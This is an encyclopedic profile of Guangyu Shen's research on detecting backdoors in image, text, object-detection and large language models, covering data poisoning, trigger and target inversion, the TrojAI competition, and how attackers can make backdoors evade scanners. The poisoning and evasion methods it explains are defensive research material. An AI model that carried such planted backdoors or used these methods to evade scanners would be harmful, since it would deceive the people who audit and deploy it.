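# Guangyu Shen's research on backdoor scanning, trigger inversion and LLM jailbreaks

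## Guangyu Shen, backdoors and the TrojAI competition

Guangyu Shen, who also goes by Noah, is a computer scientist who works on AI security and safety. Shen is best known for research on backdoors (also called trojans), which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model during training and that appear only when the input contains a secret cue. With colleagues at Purdue University, Shen built scanners, programs that check a trained model for backdoors without being given the cue. The group started with image classifiers, then worked on models that process text or locate objects in photographs, and later on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Shen has also studied jailbreaks, inputs that get a safety-trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

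The work matters because many organisations download models or pay contractors to train them. They can measure how well a model performs, but they usually cannot see its training data, and a competent attacker adds a backdoor without reducing the model's performance.

### Career

Shen studied software engineering at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, took a master's degree at Purdue, and in 2020 began a doctorate in computer science there under Xiangyu Zhang. Zhang works on AI security, software analysis and cyber forensics, and debugs neural networks much as a programmer debugs code, by inspecting their internal states. Nearly all of Shen's papers are joint work, and on many Shen shares first authorship with a Purdue colleague, most often Yingqi Liu or Siyuan Cheng.

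Shen was an applied scientist intern at Amazon Web Services' AI lab in the summers of 2023 and 2024. Shen also worked on the red-teaming entry that won the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in attacking and defending AI coding assistants.

In September 2026 Shen joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist in Frontier Safety Mitigations. On a personal homepage, Shen describes the job as identifying and mitigating misaligned behaviours in the most capable ("frontier") models, and lists a contribution to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report covers safeguards during training and use, monitoring after launch, and assessments of misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the public on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

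### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose an attacker controls the training data for a model that sorts photographs of traffic signs into 43 classes. The attacker picks a trigger, the secret cue, and a target, the answer the cue should produce. Here the trigger is a white square, four pixels by four, in the bottom right corner, and the target is a speed-limit sign. In an attack called data poisoning, the attacker stamps the square onto some of the training images, relabels those images as the speed-limit sign, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model learns to recognise traffic signs, but it also learns to label any image with that square in the corner as the speed-limit sign.

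In the 2019 paper *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model in this way, with a randomly chosen target class. Across their experiments, 10 to 20 per cent of the training images were poisoned. The finished model assigned 97.4 per cent of stamped images to the target class, a figure known as the attack success rate. It classified 96.5 per cent of ordinary images correctly, against 96.8 per cent for a model trained on clean data. A buyer who tests the model on ordinary photographs therefore sees almost nothing wrong, and would not normally have a clean version to compare it with. A larger test set helps only if it happens to contain the square, and the buyer does not know the trigger's shape, colour or position.

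Planting a backdoor means changing the model, whereas an adversarial example is an input that an attacker adjusts after training until an untampered model gets it wrong. The two are easy to confuse because a small patch that causes misclassification could be either, and this later caused trouble for scanners.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, consider an attacker who downloads a public model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. Training a model in-house reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because large training sets come from the open web and nobody can check every item. Some public datasets are lists of links to pages on many domains, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and serve altered content from it.

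The same authors acknowledge that this is mostly a demonstrated possibility. Most public cases are academic proofs of concept or fairly simple attempts. When researchers ran the programme's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

### Neural Cleanse and trigger inversion

The buyer does have the model itself. A defender with white-box access (access to the weights and gradients) can search for an input pattern that would act as a trigger and judge the model by what the search finds. This is called trigger inversion, and Shen's work starts from a version of it called Neural Cleanse.

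The idea rests on a difference in size. In a clean model, it takes a large change to make pictures of every other sign come out as a speed limit. In the poisoned model it takes sixteen pixels, because training has created a shortcut. So for each class in turn Wang and colleagues look for the smallest pattern that flips clean inputs to that class. They describe the stamping of a pattern onto an image, pixel by pixel, as

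A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and then solve

minimise over m and Δ:  ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|,  for x in X

Here x is a clean image from the defender's set X, and t is the class under suspicion. Δ is the pattern, a full grid of pixel colours. The mask m is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 replaces the original pixel with the pattern's and 0 leaves it unchanged. The function f gives the model's prediction for the stamped image, and ℓ is the classification loss, which is low when that prediction is t. The size penalty |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers. The weight λ sets the balance between small size and success, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the pattern changes the prediction to t for more than 99 per cent of the clean images. Because the mask can take fractional values, the expression is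 differentiable, and gradient descent can improve the pattern in small steps.

One search per class gives one candidate pattern per class. What remains is to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. For a candidate of size s the authors compute an anomaly index,

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the median is that of all the candidates' sizes, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those sizes from it. A class with an index above 2 on the small side counts as the target of a backdoor.

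In the traffic-sign model, the search found a pattern in the correct corner with a mask sum of 14.7, against 16 for the real square. The most suspicious class had an index above 3 in all six backdoored models, including four face recognisers, and below 2 in their clean counterparts. Identifying the target class was harder. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, the method flagged the true target and 23 other classes that were not targets. The search also does not always recover the attacker's trigger. For one face model, it produced a pattern less than a tenth of the original's size, in a different part of the image. This hardly matters for detection, since the pattern still exposes the shortcut, but a defender can't assume that it matches the trigger the attacker used.

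Shen's later papers set out to address several weaknesses of this scheme, the plainest being that it is slow. Scanning the 1,283-person model took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all, and the paper put a full analysis of its most complicated models at up to 17 days. Stopping every search early and finishing only the promising ones, along with a random sample for comparison, cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

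The basic objective also assumes a universal backdoor, one that works on inputs of every class. A label-specific backdoor works only on inputs of one chosen class, and trying every pair of source and target classes in the traffic-sign model takes 1,806 searches instead of 43. Text is harder to search because words are discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust them gradually as it can pixel colours. The method also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, which an attacker who knows about the method can try to avoid.

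### How TrojAI tested scanners

The Purdue group developed most of its scanners in the competition run by TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence community. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and to include mitigation, which means removing a backdoor from a model that one wants to keep. Reese and colleagues, including Shen and others from Purdue, wrote the final report, dated 23 January 2026.

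The programme ran in rounds, each focused on one kind of model. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds used text models, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware classifiers and, from April 2024, LLMs. The evaluators built 19,264 models in total, roughly half of them with backdoors, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters.

For each round, the evaluators released some models for the teams to practise on and kept the rest hidden. Each team sent its scanner as a self-contained program to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it on the hidden models without a network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The programme was meant to produce a check that a buyer could automate, so the teams never handled the hidden models, which they could otherwise have examined by hand.

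Scanners also had to be fast. In round 10, which used object detectors, each scanner had 10 minutes per model, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. The number of practice models also fell, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first LLM round, which made it harder to tune a scanner to the quirks of one set of models.

False alarms were a persistent problem. A classifier can look backdoored if it is badly trained and keeps confusing two classes, or if it is vulnerable to adversarial examples. The evaluators tried to make their models accurate and robust enough to avoid these false alarms, but they did not fully succeed, and teams had to add their own filters.

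The competition's scoring changed over time. A scanner returns a probability p that a model has a backdoor, and at first the main measure was cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models. Lower is better, and a scanner that always answers 0.5 gets 0.69. Answering 0.9 for a clean model gives a loss of 2.3, and answering 1.0 gives an infinite loss, so teams learned to clip their answers away from 0 and 1. They also spent a lot of time calibrating probabilities instead of improving detection.

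IARPA eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ordering. It can disagree badly with cross-entropy. In August 2020, a team from Indiana University reached a ROC-AUC of 0.71, well above chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than answering 0.5 for every model.

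### The Purdue team's record

Reese and colleagues give results in 17 rounds for trigger-inversion methods from three teams: Purdue, Indiana and the research institute SRI. Purdue has results in 12 of those rounds. The last column below shows the best ROC-AUC from the other two teams, where either has an entry.

| Round | Type of model | Purdue ROC-AUC | Purdue cross-entropy | Best other ROC-AUC |
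|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | 0.30 | none listed |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.88 (SRI) |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.91 (SRI) |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.93 (SRI) |
| March 2021 | Text, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.95 (Indiana) |
| April 2021 | Text, sentiment | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.79 (Indiana) |
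| May 2021 | Text, named entities | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 (Indiana) |
| September 2021 | Text, question answering | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.84 (Indiana) |
| January 2022 | Text, mixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.85 (SRI) |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.17 | none listed |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.28 | none listed |
| April 2024 | LLM | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 (SRI) |

The scores are striking mainly for their consistency, with ROC-AUC never falling below 0.90 across four years and very different kinds of model. The perfect score in the last round should be read with some caution because the hidden test set held only 12 models, compared with 288 in some of the image rounds.

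On the homepage, Shen reports first place in 14 of 20 TrojAI rounds. In an older version of the page, from about early 2024, Shen listed twelve rounds in which the team had ranked first: 1 to 4, 6 to 10, 12, 13 and 15. The two LLM rounds that the Purdue researchers report winning afterwards would bring the total to fourteen. The older list also matches the table. It omits round 5 (March 2021), where Indiana did slightly better on both measures, and includes round 4 (February 2021), where SRI had the higher ROC-AUC but Purdue had the lower cross-entropy, 0.32 against 0.34.

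These results came from several scanners. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that work on images often fail on text, and that each new kind of model required substantial new work from the teams. At Purdue, that work produced K-Arm for image classifiers, PICCOLO and DBS for text models, Django and ODSCAN for object detectors, and BAIT for LLMs.

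## Scanning image, object-detection and text models

To look for both universal and label-specific backdoors, Neural Cleanse runs one search for each class and one for each ordered pair of classes, or N² searches for a model with N classes. A 23-class model needs 529 searches, 23 for universal backdoors and 506 for label-specific ones. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class model from the second TrojAI round within 15 hours.

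Wang and colleagues' shortcut of finishing only the promising searches was unreliable on these models. In one 14-class model, the true target's pattern was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so a scanner that kept only the five classes with the smallest patterns would have discarded the target. Across the practice models of the first four rounds, the shortcut averaged 58 per cent accuracy, which is not much better than guessing because roughly half the models had backdoors.

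### How K-Arm divides its time

K-Arm, the scanner that Shen and Yingqi Liu led jointly, treats choosing which search to run as a multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler must divide a limited number of pulls on slot machines with unknown payouts between trying new machines and returning to good ones. In K-Arm, each possible search is one machine, or "arm".

The scanner works in short rounds. In each round it takes one arm and uses essentially the same objective as Neural Cleanse to look for a pattern that is smaller than the arm's previous one and still flips more than 99 per cent of the clean images. If it finds none within ten passes over the images, the round fails. Every arm gets two rounds as a warm-up. After that, K-Arm picks one arm per round, at random 30 per cent of the time and otherwise by taking the arm with the highest score:

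A = (s₁ − s) / t + β / s

Here s₁ is the size of the first working pattern that the arm produced, s is the size of its current pattern, t is the time spent on it so far, and β is a constant set to 100,000. The first term rewards patterns that shrink quickly and the second rewards patterns that are already small. (The paper's printed formula has s − s₁, which would penalise fast shrinkage. The order used here follows the authors' explanation in words.)

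Suppose an arm's pattern has shrunk from 2,000 to 1,000 in ten units of time. Shrinkage and small size then each contribute 100 to the arm's score. If the pattern reaches 400 after twenty units, shrinkage contributes 80 and small size contributes 250, so size outweighs shrinkage as the search goes on. The pattern for a clean class often shrinks at first and then gets stuck, so its score drops and the search moves to other arms. The random picks let the search return to a true target that started badly.

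The search ends when it finds a small enough pattern or runs out of time. K-Arm reports a TrojAI model as backdoored if the smallest pattern has a mask sum below 300, rather than looking for outliers among the classes as Neural Cleanse does. The authors raised the limit to 350 for models trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes.

With hundreds of arms, even two rounds each takes a lot of computation, so K-Arm first discards unpromising arms in a pre-screening step. The screening relies on a side effect of poisoning. When an attacker relabels patched stop signs as speed limits, the model learns to connect the speed-limit label with the patch and, more weakly, with stop signs themselves, so the target's logit (the raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability) tends to be high even on clean images. For universal backdoors, K-Arm keeps a class only if its logit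 is in the top quarter for at least 65 per cent of the clean images; for a label-specific pair, it requires 90 per cent of the source class's images. On ImageNet, this cut 1,000 universal candidates to 20.

### Planted triggers and natural look-alikes

Small patterns can also change a clean model's output, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted it. For example, pasting a dog's nose onto pictures of cats may be enough to make a clean model classify them as dogs. In one clean TrojAI model, the search found a small pattern that turned class 4 into class 20 and resembled the symbol in the middle of the class 20 sign. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported that model as backdoored. ABS is an earlier scanner from Zhang's group that looks for individual neurons with an unusually strong effect on the output.

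K-Arm uses a symmetry check to distinguish backdoors from natural resemblance between classes. If two signs look alike, a small pattern can make the model classify the first as the second, and a similarly small one can do the reverse. A planted trigger normally works in only one direction, because the poisoned training created no shortcut back. K-Arm therefore searches for a trigger in both directions and ranks each pair of classes by the ratio of the two scores. A high ratio suggests a backdoor. K-Arm applies this check only to label-specific searches, because the two were rarely confused in universal searches.

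In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) compare the internal features that a candidate trigger changes with those that normally separate the two classes, and dismiss the candidate if the features are largely the same. On TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, where existing scanners could raise hundreds of false alarms, the method removed 78 to 100 per cent of them. It also increased missed backdoors by up to 30 per cent, which could be a poor trade for a buyer who worries more about missing a compromised model than about investigating a few false alarms.

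### What K-Arm achieved

The K-Arm paper's main comparison uses 3,231 practice models from TrojAI rounds 1 to 4. It excludes backdoors triggered by an Instagram filter, because some rival scanners could not handle them, and includes those triggered by a coloured polygon. Each cell shows accuracy and average scanning time per model.

| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
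| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 624 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| Neural Cleanse, early selection | 71%, 508 s | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
| ABS | 67%, 543 s | 62%, 1,527 s | 71%, 1,435 s | 79%, 525 s |
| K-Arm, search only | 90%, 276 s | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry | – | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

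Pre-screening made the scanner more than ten times faster and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The symmetry check then raised accuracy by 9 to 14 points but roughly doubled the scanning time. Small natural patterns that pass for triggers were therefore a large part of the problem, and they also help explain why exhaustive search did so badly. Neural Cleanse searches clean classes as thoroughly as the real target, and Shen and colleagues argue that this extra searching produces more such patterns.

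On ImageNet, the full method classified every model correctly, though the tests were small. For seven models with universal backdoors and seven clean ones, K-Arm took 224 seconds per model, compared with about 61 hours for Neural Cleanse.

The hidden competition models were a stricter test and included the filter triggers. At the time of the paper's submission, K-Arm ranked first, second, first and second in the four rounds, with cross-entropy losses of 0.30, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.33. It met the programme's target of 0.348 in every round except the second. Shen's older list of wins includes all four rounds, and the final TrojAI report gives slightly lower losses for rounds 2 and 4, so the team probably improved its entries after writing the paper.

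Some backdoors stay hidden however long the search runs. The researchers sampled 100 backdoored models from each round and tracked how the true target's pattern ranked by size. It was the smallest in 60 to 70 per cent of models after the warm-up, and this share levelled off at around 90 per cent as the search continued. In about one in ten models, the true target's pattern never became the smallest.

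### Text models: PICCOLO and DBS

Words, unlike pixel values, cannot change in small steps. A text model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. A search can adjust those numbers smoothly, but the result generally matches no entry in the table, so an attacker could not type it. Trying every word is feasible for one-word triggers, but a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases.

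The Purdue scanners avoid this problem by searching over probabilities. For each position in the trigger, the search assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary and feeds the model the average of the entries' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Probabilities can change smoothly, so gradient descent works again. But a blend of many words may flip the model's answer when no single word in it would.

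*PICCOLO*, a 2022 paper led jointly by Liu and Shen, deals with this after the search. It takes the words that received high probabilities and tests how strongly the model reacts to them, on the reasoning that a backdoored model should be unusually sensitive to its trigger words. The method is aimed at complex triggers and transformer models, whereas earlier scanners did well only with single characters or words. The group's entry for TrojAI rounds 5 to 7 is in PurduePAML's code archive, *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection*. In those text rounds, which ran from March to May 2021, Purdue's ROC-AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94.

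DBS, short for dynamic bound-scaling, tackles the blends during the search. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, use the softmax function, which turns a list of scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Lowering the temperature T gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring token. With a vocabulary of two tokens scored 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the first token 73 per cent of the probability, so the model receives a mixture of both. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token gets more than 99.9 per cent, so the mixture is almost entirely that token.

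A search that started at a temperature of 0.1 could hardly move from its first guess, because in this example a small change in the first token's score shifts its probability over 400 times less at 0.1 than at 1. DBS therefore starts at a higher temperature, where it can compare many words, and lowers it in stages until it settles on one. It can also raise the temperature again if it settles on the wrong words. This failure is easy to recognise, unlike in most optimisation problems, where nobody knows whether a better solution exists. A real trigger would make the model give the target answer almost every time, so a poor result at a low temperature means that the search has chosen the wrong words.

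Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,600 models, about half of them backdoored, covering three language tasks, four attacks and seven architectures. DBS outperformed four existing methods, and they also used it to remove backdoors.

### Object detectors: Django and ODSCAN

An image classifier assigns one label to each image, while an object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. The detector produces many more boxes than it displays. SSD, a common design, generates 8,732 candidate boxes for an image of 300 by 300 pixels. It then drops those with low confidence and those that duplicate a better box, which leaves about eight on a typical photograph.

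Attackers also have more options. A trigger can change an object's label, make the object disappear, shift its box, or make the detector report an object where there is none. The scanner has to find the trigger without knowing where it belongs or which box it affects. In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues count about two billion possible boxes in an image of this size, and a naive search would have to try every trigger position with every box.

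Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Django* that a real trigger affects only a few of the candidate boxes near an object. This causes problems for a direct adaptation of Neural Cleanse, which looks for a pattern that flips all the nearby boxes and averages the loss over them. In one model, 84 boxes surrounded the object and the attacker's trigger changed about ten. The other boxes dominate the average and pull the search towards changes that the backdoor never makes. With a trigger that makes objects disappear, the average loss can instead be too low, because most nearby boxes already count as background. It can fall below 0.1 while the attack success rate is still zero.

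Django therefore gives each box its own weight. The loss for a box is

−o · φ · log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the target class and o is the box's overlap with the real object. The weight φ follows a bell curve over a power of p, and the search adjusts the curve's centre and width as it goes. The curve begins broad, then narrows and moves towards higher probabilities. The search thus concentrates on boxes that are close to flipping, and spends little effort on those that have already flipped or never will.

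Like K-Arm, Django first uses clean images to pick likely pairs of source and target classes. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, this reduced the average number of pairs from 6,320 to about 93. On 168 TrojAI models, Django's average ROC-AUC was 0.913, against roughly 0.59 for the adapted scanners. An ablation on traffic-sign detectors, with only eight models behind each figure, suggests that choosing the pairs matters more than weighting the boxes. Removing the weights lowered ROC-AUC from between 0.875 and 1.0 to 0.75 on all three architectures, while removing the pair selection lowered it to between 0.5 and 0.625 and caused scans to reach the one-hour limit.

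ODSCAN, which Siyuan Cheng and Shen led jointly, covers a wider range of attacks and narrows the search in several ways. Triggers rarely work far from an object, so it tries positions only on or near objects. It also treats a shifted box as two label changes, in which the original box becomes background and a previously invisible box becomes an object. The detector's own 8,732 boxes cover almost any area of interest, so the scanner considers only those instead of all two billion possible boxes. Finally, it identifies the affected box during optimisation. It first optimises a pattern against all the eligible boxes, and in the paper's example a few began to stand out within 20 passes. It then weights each box by its probability for the target class, which concentrates the search on those few.

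Object detectors without a backdoor can also have patterns that resemble triggers, because natural adversarial patches can succeed on more than half of images. ODSCAN uses confidence to filter these out. It counts a pattern as a trigger only if it succeeds on at least 60 per cent of images and the model gives the target class a confidence of at least 0.8.

Cheng and colleagues evaluated ODSCAN on 594 models, according to their introduction. In the main comparison, on TrojAI models, it classified 94.7 per cent correctly, compared with 56 to 62 per cent for four adapted trigger-inversion scanners. It came first in round 13 with a ROC-AUC of 0.926, and the next team scored 0.763.

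Sources differ on the result of round 10. The paper ranks ODSCAN second, with 0.951 against the winner's 0.963. But the final TrojAI report credits Purdue with 0.96 and a loss of 0.17, which match the paper's figures for the winner, and Shen's older list counts the round as a win. A separate Purdue entry may explain the difference.

### Where trigger inversion fails

All these scanners are designed for a compact trigger that works in much the same form on every input. The K-Arm paper excludes large triggers, including image filters and combinations of ordinary objects, although the team's competition entry had to deal with filters. Django covers only fixed polygons. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) criticises existing scanners for object detectors because they need many clean images or rely on assumptions about the trigger. The first criticism doesn't fit Django or ODSCAN well, since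 Django uses ten clean images per class and ODSCAN about twenty. The second is fair. ODSCAN did reconstruct a hollow circle and a traffic sign used as triggers, but it was given the target class in that test. In text, a trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure, which a list of suspicious words can't capture.

An attacker can also train a model to evade the scanner. Shen and colleagues tried this on K-Arm's pre-screening by penalising high target logits on clean images. Their strongest attack that still worked cut detection from 100 to 40 per cent, but it also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 80 to 65.5 per cent, which a buyer might well notice.

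K-Arm did worse in a later test. In *UMA*, Zhao, Li and Chen (2024) ran several scanners on 1,000 image classifiers from a 2022 competition. The organisers had made the backdoors hard to find by keeping each backdoored model close to a clean one in its weights and internal features, and half of the triggers were patterns blended into the image instead of patches. K-Arm missed every backdoor and had a ROC-AUC of 0.50. Neural Cleanse, which K-Arm had clearly beaten on TrojAI, averaged 0.72.

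K-Arm's score of exactly 0.50 on all four image datasets matches that of a scanner that returns the same answer for every model, which could happen if pre-screening rejected all the candidates. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they set K-Arm's thresholds, and according to the notes to the published code, PurduePAML's *K-Arm Backdoor Optimization*, other types of model may need different settings. Better tuning might have helped, but a buyer with a single suspect model has no labelled examples to tune on.

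UMA reached 0.91 by changing the model before searching it. For each class, it retrains the model to remove the class's normal features while trying to leave any backdoor intact. This makes natural patterns that act like triggers harder to find, but a planted backdoor should still work. UMA also tests each pattern it finds on a roughly retrained clean model. If the pattern works there too, it is probably a natural weakness.

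Even this approach works through a list of possible target classes. A chatbot has no such list because it can produce any text, which is one reason these methods fail on LLMs.

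## Scanning large language models for backdoors

Meta's open model Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a backdoor target of seven tokens could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3.4 × 10³¹. A scanner can run a separate search for each class of an image classifier, but there are too many sequences to do the same here.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tried to get around this by searching for the trigger and the target together. The search adjusted a trigger until the model gave the same next token for every prompt, took that token as the start of the target, and moved on to the next. Each added token made the search harder, because the trigger also had to keep making the model produce all the earlier ones. On a Llama 2 model with a known backdoor, four search methods, including the group's own DBS, got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and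 target give a loss of 0.1.

### Searching for the target

Shen and Siyuan Cheng jointly led the work on BAIT, a scanner that searches only for a backdoor's target, not its trigger. This approach, called target inversion, relies on the fact that LLMs generate text one token at a time, predicting each token from the prompt and the answer so far.

Suppose an attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger with "Click [malicious link] for more information". In every poisoned example, the link follows both the trigger and the word "Click", so the model learns to connect the link with each of them. A defender who starts the model's answer with "Click" may therefore get the rest of the sentence without knowing the trigger.

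BAIT takes about 20 ordinary prompts and starts the answer to each with the same token. If that token is "Click", a clean model continues differently depending on whether the prompt asks about national parks, a children's meal or the news, while the backdoored model continues with the same link every time. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, so for Llama 2 it tests 32,000 starting points instead of 32,000⁷ possible seven-token targets. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so it works with black-box access.

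### The theorem behind BAIT

The paper's Theorem 4.4 gives a lower bound on how strongly the start of a target predicts the next token. One of its two assumptions is that the trigger and target occur only in the poisoned examples, which make up a share ε of the training data.

The second is that a trained model gives every token in an answer about the same probability. If α is the average probability that the model gives to the whole m-token target when the trigger is present, each target token gets a probability of about α^(1/m). Likewise, if β is the average probability of the correct answer to a clean prompt, each token of that answer gets about β^(1/m). This was roughly true in a test on a Llama 2 model, where the per-token probability for clean answers ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 across steps, against a predicted 0.81.

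Now let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's token number t when the answer already contains the t − 1 tokens before it. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens and any t from 2 to m, the theorem states that, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

The two terms in the denominator represent the two ways an answer could begin like the target. Either the trigger is present, or a clean answer happens to start with the same token. If the second case is very rare, that opening token is strong evidence of the trigger, so the rest of the target becomes likely.

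The paper's values for one Llama 3 model are α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, with a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens. The second term in the denominator is about 0.0000013. At step 2 the bound is roughly 0.00915 / 0.00978, or 0.94, and by step 10 it falls to 0.0064 / 0.00818, or 0.78. A bound above 0.5 means the target token is the model's most probable choice, so a defender with the right first token could recover the whole target by taking the most probable token at each step.

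The bound is less reliable than these numbers make it look. The second term is tiny because the proof assumes all wrong first tokens are equally likely, but real answers often start with the same few words. If one clean answer in a hundred began with the target's first word, the bound at step 2 would drop to about 0.46. The proof also gives every prompt the same chance ε of containing the trigger, although any particular prompt either contains it or does not, so strictly it guarantees nothing about clean prompts, which are the ones BAIT uses.

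Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real values can fall below the bound. Their measurements support the method better than the proof does. Across four backdoored models, the observed probabilities matched the bound closely where the backdoor was strong, and less well in the Llama 3 model.

### From the theorem to a working scanner

A defender does not know α, β or ε, so BAIT uses a substitute called the Q-score. At each step, BAIT averages the chosen token's probability over the 20 prompts, and the Q-score is the mean of these averages over the sequence. BAIT reports a model as backdoored if any sequence scores above 0.9, and the highest-scoring sequence is its estimate of the target.

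Taking the top token at each step was unreliable. In one Llama 2 model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The scanner chose "are", generated text about looking for an experienced web developer, and ended with a Q-score of 0.37, so it missed the backdoor. Twenty prompts were too few. The probability of "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across different sets of 20, but settled at 0.68 with 300 prompts.

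BAIT addresses this by looking one token ahead. After "We are", the most likely next word was "looking", with a probability of 0.17. After "We have", it was "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99, so the scanner now chooses "have" over "are".

Doing this at every step is slow, so BAIT first measures the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Below 0.5, BAIT takes the top token. Between 0.5 and 1, it looks ahead from each of the top five tokens. At 1 or above, it discards that first word, since the probability should not be so spread out for a real target.

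In a test on ten models, the simple version had a ROC-AUC of 0.70. Looking ahead at every step, certain or not, raised this to 1.00 but took 3,076 seconds per model. The entropy rule kept that score and cut the time to 538 seconds, mainly because most first words can be dropped early.

### What BAIT's own tests found

Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models with six kinds of attack. In the main comparison, which covers 122 of them, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. BAIT also made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. The researchers then tested one backdoored and one clean model for each of four newer attacks. The backdoored models scored at least 0.91 and the clean ones at most 0.57.

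The remaining three were closed OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The service returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, but BAIT still flagged all three models and recovered two of the targets exactly. The third target was "Micheal! He is the best!", but BAIT produced a sentence about Micheal's impeachment instead.

Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. Scanning a Llama 2 model took about five minutes, while a Gemma model of similar size, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took about 40. Shen and colleagues published the code and 91 models for testing it.

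BAIT also earned Purdue a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's LLM round. SRI's method matched that score and had a slightly lower cross-entropy loss (0.28 against 0.32), so the round is not evidence that BAIT was better. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt at the revised round, without tuning and weeks before another team submitted an entry.

The BAIT team also tried to defeat its own scanner. One approach was to scatter words from the target through ordinary training answers, so that the first word no longer predicted the second. The Q-score fell just below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40 per cent of the training data, and the model's score on ordinary tasks then fell by a third.

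Another attack trains the model on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, too low for BAIT to detect either backdoor. Shen and colleagues play this down because the attacks worked only about half the time, but such a backdoor could still do a lot of damage. When they doubled the poisoned data, the attacks became reliable and BAIT detected them.

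### Outside tests and functional backdoors

BAIT is built for fixed-target backdoors, which always produce the same text. A functional backdoor triggers a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code or answering harmful requests, and the wording of the output varies. This leaves BAIT much less to search for, because there may be no single sentence for the model to complete.

BAIT has difficulty with poisoned code models. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tested it on models that an attacker had trained to write code with one of three security flaws. The same flaw can appear with different variable and file names, which lowers the Q-score. Clean code is also often repetitive. Given the word "month", a harmless model may list the months in the same way for every prompt, which resembles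 a planted target in BAIT's scan.

BAIT's F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, were 0.24, 0.06 and 0.22 for the three flaws. It wrongly flagged 70 per cent of clean models. Even when the researchers supplied the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 42.9 per cent of 84 poisoned models. BAIT was not meant for half of those models, which had no trigger and produced the flaw in ordinary use, but it also did badly on the half with triggers.

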